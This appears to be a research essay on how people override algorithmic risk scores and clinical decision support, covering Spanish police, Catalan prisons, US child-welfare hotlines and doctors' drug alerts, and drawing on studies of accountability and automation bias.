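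The 95% figure for unchanged scores is older still. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) took it from a work published in 2014. *AI that suggests solutions* (Martínez Cristóbal and Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats the figure from Eticas as evidence that officers defer to the system. The Ministry has replaced the questionnaire at least twice since 2014, so the figure is weak evidence about what officers do today.

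The departure rate would be hard to interpret even if it were new, because officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. Suppose they think the level is too low in 50 of 1,000 cases and too high in another 80. They can change only the 50, so the system records a departure rate of 5%, although the officers disagreed with 13% of the levels.

Officers can also change the result without overriding it. They may complete the first questionnaire as often as they need to before they send the police report to the court, within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the report. The rule is meant to let them replace "don't know" with real answers as they learn more. But an officer who thinks the risk level is too low could also raise it by changing a borderline answer, such as one about the man's jealousy, and the record would show no override.

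VioGén's accuracy is hard to measure. If the police protect a woman rated high risk and her former partner stays away, the prediction may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked. Eticas cites researchers who point out that, for legal and ethical reasons, the police cannot set up a control group to tell which. Individual failures are easier to find. Sanz Gallardo describes Lobna Hemid, who was murdered in 2022 after VioGén had rated her risk as low. One such case can't establish an error rate, but it explains why the Ministry lets officers raise a risk level.

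But the one-way rule has a drawback. According to Eticas, the designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match police resources. If an officer has to keep visiting a woman whose level is plainly too high, another woman may get fewer visits.

### Prisoners in Catalonia and job seekers in Poland

Catalonia's prisons have used a score called RisCanvi since 2009. It predicts suicide or self-harm, violence in prison, escape or another breach of the sentence, any reoffending, and violent reoffending. Teams of prison staff consult it when they propose leave, a more open regime or parole. A judge who supervises sentences then sees the score in the team's report and can reject it, but has to justify doing so.

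In 2024 the firm Dribia published an audit of RisCanvi. According to Martínez Cristóbal, it found that the short version of the assessment missed 84% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and the full version missed 72%. The Catalan government had designed the tool to avoid labelling harmless prisoners as dangerous, which helps explain the high miss rates.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges defer to RisCanvi almost completely because they fear being blamed if they release someone with a high score who then commits a crime. This is plausible and fits what happened with bail in Kentucky, but he supports it with legal scholarship rather than a count of decisions. Fear of blame also explains deference to high scores better than deference to low ones because, as with bail, a judge who refuses leave to a prisoner with a low score takes little risk. So if judges do accept low scores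 from a tool that misses most violent reoffenders, fear of blame is probably not the main reason. They may not know about the misses, or may have no other information to use.

Poland scored unemployed people from 2014 until 2019. After an interview at the job centre, software sorted each person into one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, perhaps because leaving it alone was quickest. Fear of a scandal can't explain much of this, since a job seeker with the wrong profile rarely makes the news.

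### Allegheny County: staff who rejected faulty scores

The best evidence that people can override well comes from an accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers there decide whether a call about a child deserves an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Software calculates the score from hundreds of pieces of data about the family, such as earlier reports, benefits and criminal records. One model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

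If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the worker also sees the label "mandatory screen-in", which means the county should investigate. Despite the name, the worker can still close the case if a supervisor approves. A worker doesn't need approval to investigate a family with a low score.

The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Some inputs also changed for legitimate reasons, such as when the county later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

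De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those where the worker had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse. Workers investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool arrived, but the tool clearly influenced which ones they chose. Among referrals with a recalculated score high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

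Caseworkers did not follow the score blindly. They and their supervisors closed, without investigating, 34% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

Caseworkers did even better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When a removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the family about as often as families with the mandatory label. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

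The investigators' findings suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated families with scores in the same range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that investigators never see the score, so they could not have been copying it.

### What the hotline staff could see

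Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account, which the model did not use, and the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. The fault had affected only the copy of the data that the software used to calculate the score. A worker might therefore see a score of 12 and, in another window, a list of earlier reports that made 12 look odd.

They also knew how to read those records, because many of them had done the job without a score. This advantage may fade, because hotlines lose staff quickly and an agency may end up with mostly people who have never worked without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made decisions before the tool was introduced.

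The workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. Someone who reads the file carefully and gives the score only a little weight will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without suspecting a mistake. The result for the family is the same either way, but the agency won't get a report of a fault that nobody has noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score, although a tidy summary might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

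A duty to explain could have helped here. Someone who read thirty notes like "The score is 12, but this family has had four reports since March" would probably have asked why the model kept missing earlier reports. A supervisor who approves each override separately may never see the pattern. The workers' disagreement was most informative when they investigated despite a score that was too low, but the county required no approval for those overrides.

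### Douglas County: scores that changed two decisions

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of caseworkers deciding which reports to investigate. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams make these decisions in meetings. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and recorded 52 meetings. The researchers could transcribe 41 of them, which covered 207 reports.

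The score also runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. A child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance. Teams first read the family's history and the new report and discussed the case. They were supposed to open the score only after that, and then take it into account. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

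Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both times the score made the team more cautious. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and looked again at some cuts that nobody had fully explained. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already looking into the family.

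When the score matched the team's judgment, the team accepted it without question. They mostly ignored scores in the middle. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped them interpret it, but they did not discuss that figure.

When the score disagreed with them, they usually explained why the model was wrong and kept their decision. They gave three kinds of reason:

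- The model relied too much on the past. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns.
- It gave too much weight to certain facts, especially alcohol. One report involved parents who had been sober for two weeks, and the team thought the score was high "probably because of the alcohol".
- It lacked context, for example that a social worker was already visiting, or that the child now lived with a step-parent and not with the parent whom earlier reports had accused.

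These reasons are far better than "professional judgement", and most are specific enough to check. But some were probably wrong. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a single charge of drunk driving. The model did not use parents' criminal records, which caseworkers often forgot. They had received three hours of training on the score, and some admitted they had not read the materials. A supervisor who knew as little about the model would have accepted the drunk-driving explanation. Caseworkers were right when they said that the score took no account of the new report, which was true of every score.

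Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often when the score was higher, and found no link. They take this as further evidence that scores rarely changed decisions. It may also mean that the scores and the decisions were about different things, because otherwise high scores and investigations should have gone together even if nobody had looked at the score. The model used a family's history to predict what would happen within two years, whereas teams were perhaps deciding whether this week's report was serious enough to act on. If so, a team that closes a case with a score of 19 isn't necessarily disputing the prediction.

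The Douglas County caseworkers worked in one small office with a new tool, and they knew that researchers were recording them. Scores had more influence in Northampton County. In a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals there, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest risk, and that fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Ignoring a score can therefore do harm, even when people have thoughtful reasons for ignoring it.

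### Why some people override more than others

| | VioGén, Spain | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score affects | Police protection for the woman | Whether to investigate a report | Whether to investigate a report |
| What staff may do | Raise the level, but not lower it | Decide either way | Decide either way |
| What a departure requires | Signs of danger outside the questionnaire | A supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label | Nothing special, since the score comes without a recommendation |
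| How often staff depart | About 5%, in a work from 2014 | 34% of cases with the mandatory label | No rate, but the score changed two decisions |
| What staff know apart from the score | Mainly the interviews and records they used for the questionnaire | The call and the family's records | The report, the family's records and colleagues' views |

The most important difference between the two systems may be where the software gets its information. In Allegheny County, the software could lose a family's history while the worker still had it. In Spain, the officer fills in the questionnaire that the software uses, so a mistake in the interview misleads both. Such mistakes are likely. Martínez Cristóbal reports that more than 80% of the women interviewed for outside audits had been in shock or terrified when they answered the police's questions, and had trouble understanding them. If a woman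 is too frightened to mention a weapon, the score will be too low and the officer will have no reason to raise it. The current rules tell officers to check her answers against witnesses, relatives and documents, which should help if they have time.

Police officers often don't override VioGén's risk score. Eticas cites a finding that officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their workload. Raising a risk level also creates more work for the police, because they then have to provide more protection. In Douglas County, by contrast, teams could spend 40 minutes on a difficult report, and a caseworker with doubts could discuss them with colleagues in the room.

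Fear of blame only partly explains how Spanish officers respond to the software. Martínez Cristóbal argues that an official who contradicts it takes all the blame if things go wrong, and gives the example of a violent man whose risk level an official lowered. But VioGén does not let officers lower the level it has just assigned. An officer who raises the level wrongly wastes some patrols but is unlikely to face a scandal. If officers mainly feared blame, we would expect them to raise levels often.

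Blame and procedure both push child protection workers towards caution. Workers in Allegheny County needed permission only to close a case, and they corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. A team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". But a supervisor's approval can also reassure workers, because the supervisor then shares responsibility for closing a case with the mandatory label. This may be one reason so many were willing to ask for it.

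### What a departure rate can't tell you

Critics of VioGén treat the 5% rate as proof that officers defer to the software, and a defender could treat it as proof that the software is usually right. It proves neither. Imagine three agencies that each handle 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no recommendation, and whose staff override 50 of them:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that staff override | Right ones that staff override | Wrong decisions in the end |
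|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive staff | 60 | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| Poor model, passive staff | 300 | 30 | 20 | 290 |
| Good model, staff who override at random | 60 | 3 | 47 | 104 |

All three have a departure rate of 5%. In the last agency, staff would have made fewer mistakes if they had never overridden anything.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. The Associated Press reported on research that found Allegheny County's workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. They could have been careful people correcting a mediocre model or stubborn people ignoring an excellent one. De-Arteaga and colleagues could begin to distinguish between these explanations only because the fault had given them scores they knew were wrong.

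Rare outcomes make a low rate look even more reassuring than it should. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will commit a violent crime after release. A tool misses 72% of them, as RisCanvi's full assessment reportedly did, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore gives low scores to 36 future offenders and 855 other prisoners. A judge who accepts every low score will be right about 96% of these prisoners and may come to trust the tool, although it missed most of the future offenders.

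An agency can learn more by comparing how often staff override wrong scores with how often they override right ones. It doesn't need to wait for a software fault to estimate these rates. It could draw a random sample of cases, including ones where staff agreed with the score, correct the inputs against the full file and recalculate the scores. If staff had overridden the wrong scores no more often than the right ones, they were probably not using what they knew about the family. This check would not detect a model that is wrong even with perfect data, so the agency would also have to follow up on what happened to the children.

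## What happened when doctors had to justify overriding computer advice?

Doctors prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to type a justification into the patient's record. But they override most drug-safety alerts even when they have to give a reason, and the reason they give is often a promise that they don't keep.

### Typing a reason for an antibiotic

Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging this in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2016. The 47 practices, in Boston and Los Angeles, had 248 clinicians in the trial, and each practice used none, one, two or all three methods for 18 months. Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines was asked to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician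 left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". Under "suggested alternatives", the computer displayed other treatments. Under "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

In practices with the justification prompt, the share of visits that ended in an inappropriate prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. The share also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for about seven of the 18 percentage points. Peer comparison reduced the share by about five points more than the drop in the control practices, and suggested alternatives had no clear effect.

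An agency that introduced a duty to explain and compared only the years before and after would have credited the duty with all 18 points, which could be badly misleading. In a small pilot of the same three methods, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but none of the methods had a significant effect on it. The pilot may have been too small to detect an effect. But all the clinicians had also taken a short course on when to prescribe and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, which may have contributed to the fall.

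A doctor can also lower the measured rate without prescribing fewer antibiotics, by recording a cold as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic may be appropriate. But in the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections together fell from 38.7% of visits to 24.2%, which relabelling alone could not have caused.

### Why the prompt may have worked

The clinicians in the main trial didn't see the prompt often. They had about 17,000 visits for illnesses that don't call for an antibiotic, or 68 each over 18 months. That is less than one a week, and in most of those visits they didn't want to prescribe one. The standard for prescribing was also clear, and the clinicians had just learned it. A doctor who typed "patient wants antibiotics" knew it would look bad to a colleague who opened the record.

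The possibility that someone would read their reasons may therefore have influenced clinicians more than anyone actually reading them. The trial measured how often clinicians prescribed, not whether their written reasons were true or whether anyone looked at them. It is good evidence that requiring people to explain departures from a standard can deter them from departing. This was a success because almost all of these departures were mistakes. If half of them had been right, the same fall would have meant that clinicians often followed the standard when they shouldn't have.

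The deterrent effect did not last once the prompt was removed. Jeffrey Linder, Jason Doctor and colleagues followed the practices for another year after the trial ended, and Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the results. Its end-of-trial rates are about one percentage point higher than those in the original publication.

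| Method | Inappropriate prescribing when the trial ended | A year later | Gap to the control group when the trial ended | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

A year after the prompts stopped, clinicians who had been required to justify their decisions no longer differed clearly from the control group. The gap closed partly because the control group kept improving, but mostly because the prompted clinicians got worse. Clinicians who had received the emails still prescribed less than the control group. According to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, the researchers thought that careful prescribing may have become part of these clinicians' professional self-image.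 If so, the emails changed what some doctors wanted to do, while the prompt mainly made overriding the advice more awkward.

The effect of peer comparison isn't permanent either. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 29 practices that combined a teaching session with peer-comparison feedback. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so they lost about half of the improvement.

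A review of trials with children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that methods involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. But it groups several kinds of accountability together, including audits, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from writing down reasons.

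### Choosing a reason from a menu

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied alerts about drugs that interact badly, using three years of records from 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. For the most dangerous combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs. For less dangerous combinations that were still likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the alert after choosing a reason from a menu. The doctor could promise to monitor the patient or change the dose, state that the patient had already taken both drugs without trouble, say that no good alternative existed, or pick "Other".

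Doctors overrode 60% of these 24,849 alerts. Slight and colleagues then took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly picked eight overrides from each, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug combinations and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. Some of the other 32% involved combinations that can cause a sudden fall in blood pressure, such as sildenafil, an impotence drug, with nitroglycerin, a heart drug.

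For the overrides that had passed the screening as appropriate, the researchers also checked the patients' charts to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason on the menu. Doctors chose it for 121 of these overrides but ordered the test in time for only 43 of them. Doctors who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. When doctors said that the patient already tolerated both drugs, the timing of the prescriptions supported the claim in 63 of 78 cases.

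Of the 496 overrides, 214 (43%) were both appropriate and properly followed up. Despite their greater experience, staff physicians followed up 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75% for other prescribers.

These doctors overrode the computer most often, so the average doctor probably did better. The screening also relied mainly on which drugs the doctor had combined, so the reviewers may sometimes have missed a good reason that came from knowing the patient. Even so, the result is discouraging, and few studies of explanations in any field have checked whether the reasons were true.

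Unlike most explanations, "Will monitor as recommended" is easy for software to check. Slight and colleagues allowed three weeks for the blood test that patients on the anticoagulant warfarin need, and three days for methotrexate, which can damage bone marrow. A hospital could apply the same limits automatically and remind any doctor who had promised a test but not ordered it. This would probably protect patients better than asking for a longer reason. A child-protection agency could do the same when a caseworker overrides a score and promises another visit in two weeks.

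When doctors chose "Other", the software asked them to add details, but in 80 of 98 cases they typed nothing. The researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. "Patient has already tolerated combination" was on the menu, so some of these doctors apparently had an acceptable reason and didn't select it. Doctors may therefore have a reason without entering one, as well as enter one they don't mean.

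### Alert fatigue

People who see too many alerts, most of them irrelevant, stop paying attention even to the important ones. This is called alert fatigue. Slight and colleagues cite an earlier study of a system that gave alerts too readily, in which physicians overrode 91% of drug-allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about serious drug interactions.

Doctors are often right that an alert doesn't matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study deliberately covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts would be higher. For alerts like these, a doctor who dismissed every one unread would be right about 93% of the time. A doctor who read them all would have to open about 14 to find one that mattered.

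Requiring doctors to explain their overrides adds to the burden of alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Across both hospitals, staff overrode 95% of alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7% of those overrides, or about 1.6 million. At these rates, a doctor who ordered 30 inpatient drugs a day and took 30 seconds to write a proper reason for each override would spend more than 45 minutes a day explaining.

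Making the comment compulsory doesn't solve this. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* looked at a hospital in Jeddah where staff could override red alerts only by adding a comment. They overrode 11,350 in four months, about 93 a day, so reading every comment would take up most of a supervisor's time.

The Harvard practices are evidence against the idea that doctors give good reasons as long as they rarely have to. The hospitals had already removed many of the irrelevant alerts there, and the 1,718 prescribers received 24,849 interaction alerts, or only about 14 each in three years. They may still have been tired of alerts, because they also saw other kinds, such as those about allergies and duplicate drugs. But they saw the interaction alerts about as rarely as the clinicians in the antibiotic trial saw their prompt, and still overrode most of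 them.

The menu is probably part of the explanation. A doctor can choose "will monitor as recommended" in a second without deciding to monitor anything, and the choice goes into a database that colleagues don't normally see. A doctor who has to type a justification must at least think of one, and in the antibiotic trial it stayed in the patient's record under the doctor's name. The antibiotic guidelines were also simpler to apply, because an antibiotic for a cold is nearly always wrong, while two interacting drugs may be the best treatment available. Neither study compared a menu with a text box for the same decision, so it is hard to say how much each difference mattered.

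### A block that doctors could barely get past

A hospital can also make overriding so difficult that few doctors try. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can strengthen its effect enough to cause bleeding. When a clinician in the test group ordered one drug for a patient who was taking the other, the software blocked the order almost completely.

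According to Penn Medicine, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the alerts in this group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Penn Medicine says that none of them came to harm, whereas Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the block "actually hurt people".

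The four treatment delays don't show that the block did more harm than good, though the ethics board may still have been right to stop the trial. The block produced 194 alerts, and clinicians gave up 111 of the orders. At the control group's rate they would have given up about 26, so the block prevented around 85 risky combinations. If one in twenty of those would have led to serious bleeding, the block spared about four patients a serious bleed and delayed treatment for four others. The trial counted orders, not bleeds, so the actual number of bleeds prevented is unknown.

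The trial does establish that a very strong barrier stops good overrides along with bad ones. The barrier's timing also matters, because doctors who needed the drug urgently had to get past the block before the patient could have it. A written explanation can wait until after treatment, so hospitals that want reasons for urgent overrides should let doctors act first.

### When the computer is usually right

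Most doctors have good grounds for thinking they know better than drug alerts, which are simple rules. That claim is much harder to make about the best diagnostic AI. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system coordinates language models to work through a case as a doctor would, asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis.

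*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes a test that turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A separate language model with access to the case file reveals a fact only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that in the 2026 results, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

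Microsoft was testing its own system, but others have found similar results. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a separate study in *Science* in which o1, an older OpenAI model, also did better than physicians.

Suppose a doctor and an AI with these emergency scores each diagnose 100 patients, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

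| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 38 | 42 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 11 |

A doctor who always follows the AI will diagnose 80 patients correctly, compared with 47 for one who always prefers their own diagnosis. A doctor who overrides the AI only in the nine cases where it is wrong and the doctor is right would reach 89. The option to override is therefore still worth having, but when the two disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right more than four times out of five. Nine is probably too high, because a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for the doctor too.

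If having to explain overrides only made this doctor override less often, the doctor's results would improve, as happened with antibiotics. But the doctor would also fail to help most of the nine patients whom an override could have helped. To avoid that, the hospital needs explanations that help to distinguish the nine from the 42. "Clinical judgement" can't do that, because the doctor's judgement was just as sincere in the 42.

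A reason for overriding the AI deserves more weight if it rests on information the AI didn't have. The simulation leaves little room for such reasons, since the doctor and the AI get their facts from the same file. A doctor in a hospital can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets last week. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had a similar advantage over a faulty score, because they knew what the caller had said. Real doctors can also ask a colleague or a specialist, whereas Microsoft compared its system only with individual physicians. The gap between AI and doctors may therefore be smaller in a hospital than in the test. But the AI also works from the patient's history, which will sometimes include facts that a busy doctor has missed.

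Here is how a useful note might read, with invented details:

> The AI suggested a blood clot in the lung. It did not have this morning's clear scan from her previous hospital. I think she has pneumonia and have started treatment. I will see her again at six and repeat the scan if her oxygen has dropped.

A colleague can check that the scan exists and that the doctor came back at six.

With a system like this, a doctor can also test a reason before relying on it. The doctor in the example could give the AI the scan result and ask again. If it then suggests pneumonia, the doctor no longer needs to override it. If it still suggests a clot because the symptoms began after the scan, the doctor may have learned something important. But a doctor could also keep rewording the facts until the AI agrees, much as a caseworker can edit the inputs to a score, so the hospital should keep the AI's first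 answer and everything the doctor added afterwards.

Doctors could again be asked for explanations too often. In the table, the doctor and the AI disagree about at least 51 patients in 100, and a doctor who had to explain every disagreement would soon write whatever was quickest. Disagreements should be less common in practice, because most real patients are easier to diagnose than the simulated ones. It would still be sensible to require a written reason only when the AI's diagnosis would change the treatment or is dangerous to miss.

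In hospitals, a scan or a blood test often shows within days whether an override was right. Hospitals could therefore learn much sooner than courts or child-protection agencies which kinds of reasons tend to accompany correct overrides.

Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The results could replace the invented numbers in the table, but they would not show what doctors do when they know the AI's answer and have to decide whether to override it.

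## Does a duty to explain make people think harder, or defer?

Doctors wrote fewer needless antibiotic prescriptions when they had to type a reason for them, but they may have done so either because they thought harder about each patient or because they wanted to avoid typing a reason. Psychologists have found that expecting to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions, and a duty to explain only overrides doesn't meet some of them. Such a duty also gives people a reason to defer to the AI, since accepting its recommendation requires no explanation. How much harm this does depends on how good the overrides they decided not to make would have been.

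### When having to justify a decision improves it

In their research review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn, before deciding, that they will have to justify how they decide to someone whose views they do not know. Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

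Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested some of these conditions by asking 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some people answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their answers to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others did so afterwards.

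People who knew their audience's politics moved their own opinions towards it. Those who did not know, and who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, considered more sides of the question and how they fitted together. People who had already taken a position mostly wrote in defence of it, although they too had known from the start that they would have to justify themselves. An early warning was therefore not enough to make people consider more sides. The researchers scored how complex the written thoughts were but did not test whether the opinions were correct, which is hard to do with capital punishment.

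A caseworker who must explain any override of a risk score is usually not in the best position to think carefully. She writes her note after deciding, and she probably knows what her manager thinks of the system. If the manager likes it, she may agree with the score to avoid an argument. If she does override the score, she may put her effort into defending her decision instead of testing it.

*Do the Right Thing* suggests that professionals also adjust to their audience. In this experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

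The effect of having to explain also depends on the type of decision. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. On simple tasks, people who had to justify their method did better than people who had to answer for their results. This advantage disappeared on complex tasks, where clues have to be read in combination. Many good overrides are probably complex in this way. For example, four earlier reports about a family usually suggest danger, but they mean less if all four concerned a man who has since moved out.

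Accountability can also make thinking worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountable people persisted with failing projects, paid attention to nearly useless details or became too cautious. In other experiments, accountable people estimated probabilities more realistically and took evidence against their own view more seriously. An agency therefore can't assume that every kind of accountability will help.

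### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students worked on a simple flight simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

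These students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They seem to have followed its incorrect instructions because they did not check the gauges or gave them too little weight. The aid was still useful, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of it. This is encouraging, but these participants had to answer for following bad advice as well as for rejecting good advice, whereas a comply-or-explain rule makes people explain only their overrides.

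Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable. Telling them this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they would be accountable. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so an airline could not expect the same improvement from giving pilots a new form to fill in.

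Experiments on accountability and automation are rare, and Wilkins noted in a thesis at Arizona State University that there was surprisingly little research on the subject. No published experiment seems to have required a random half of participants to justify overriding an AI, but not agreeing with it, and compared how many right and wrong recommendations each half rejected. The antibiotic trial came close, but its prompt enforced a clear guideline that was nearly always right. For AI advice, the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

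### Making people decide first

Many proposals for better oversight require people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think instead of relying on habit. Like a duty to explain, it demands extra effort, but nobody has to read or judge the result.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing with 199 people on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. Those in the cognitive forcing groups had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

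| | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think made them better at rejecting the AI's bad suggestions, but on the meals it got wrong they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing methods did not differ clearly from one another, so we can't attribute the improvement to deciding first in particular. People also tended to like the system less when it led them to better choices on the meals the AI got wrong.

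In a more recent study, deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help participants. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

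The physicians' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right, and those who decided before seeing it got 52% right. If the order made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, so this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. But it is a good reason to doubt that deciding first reliably protects people from a failing system.

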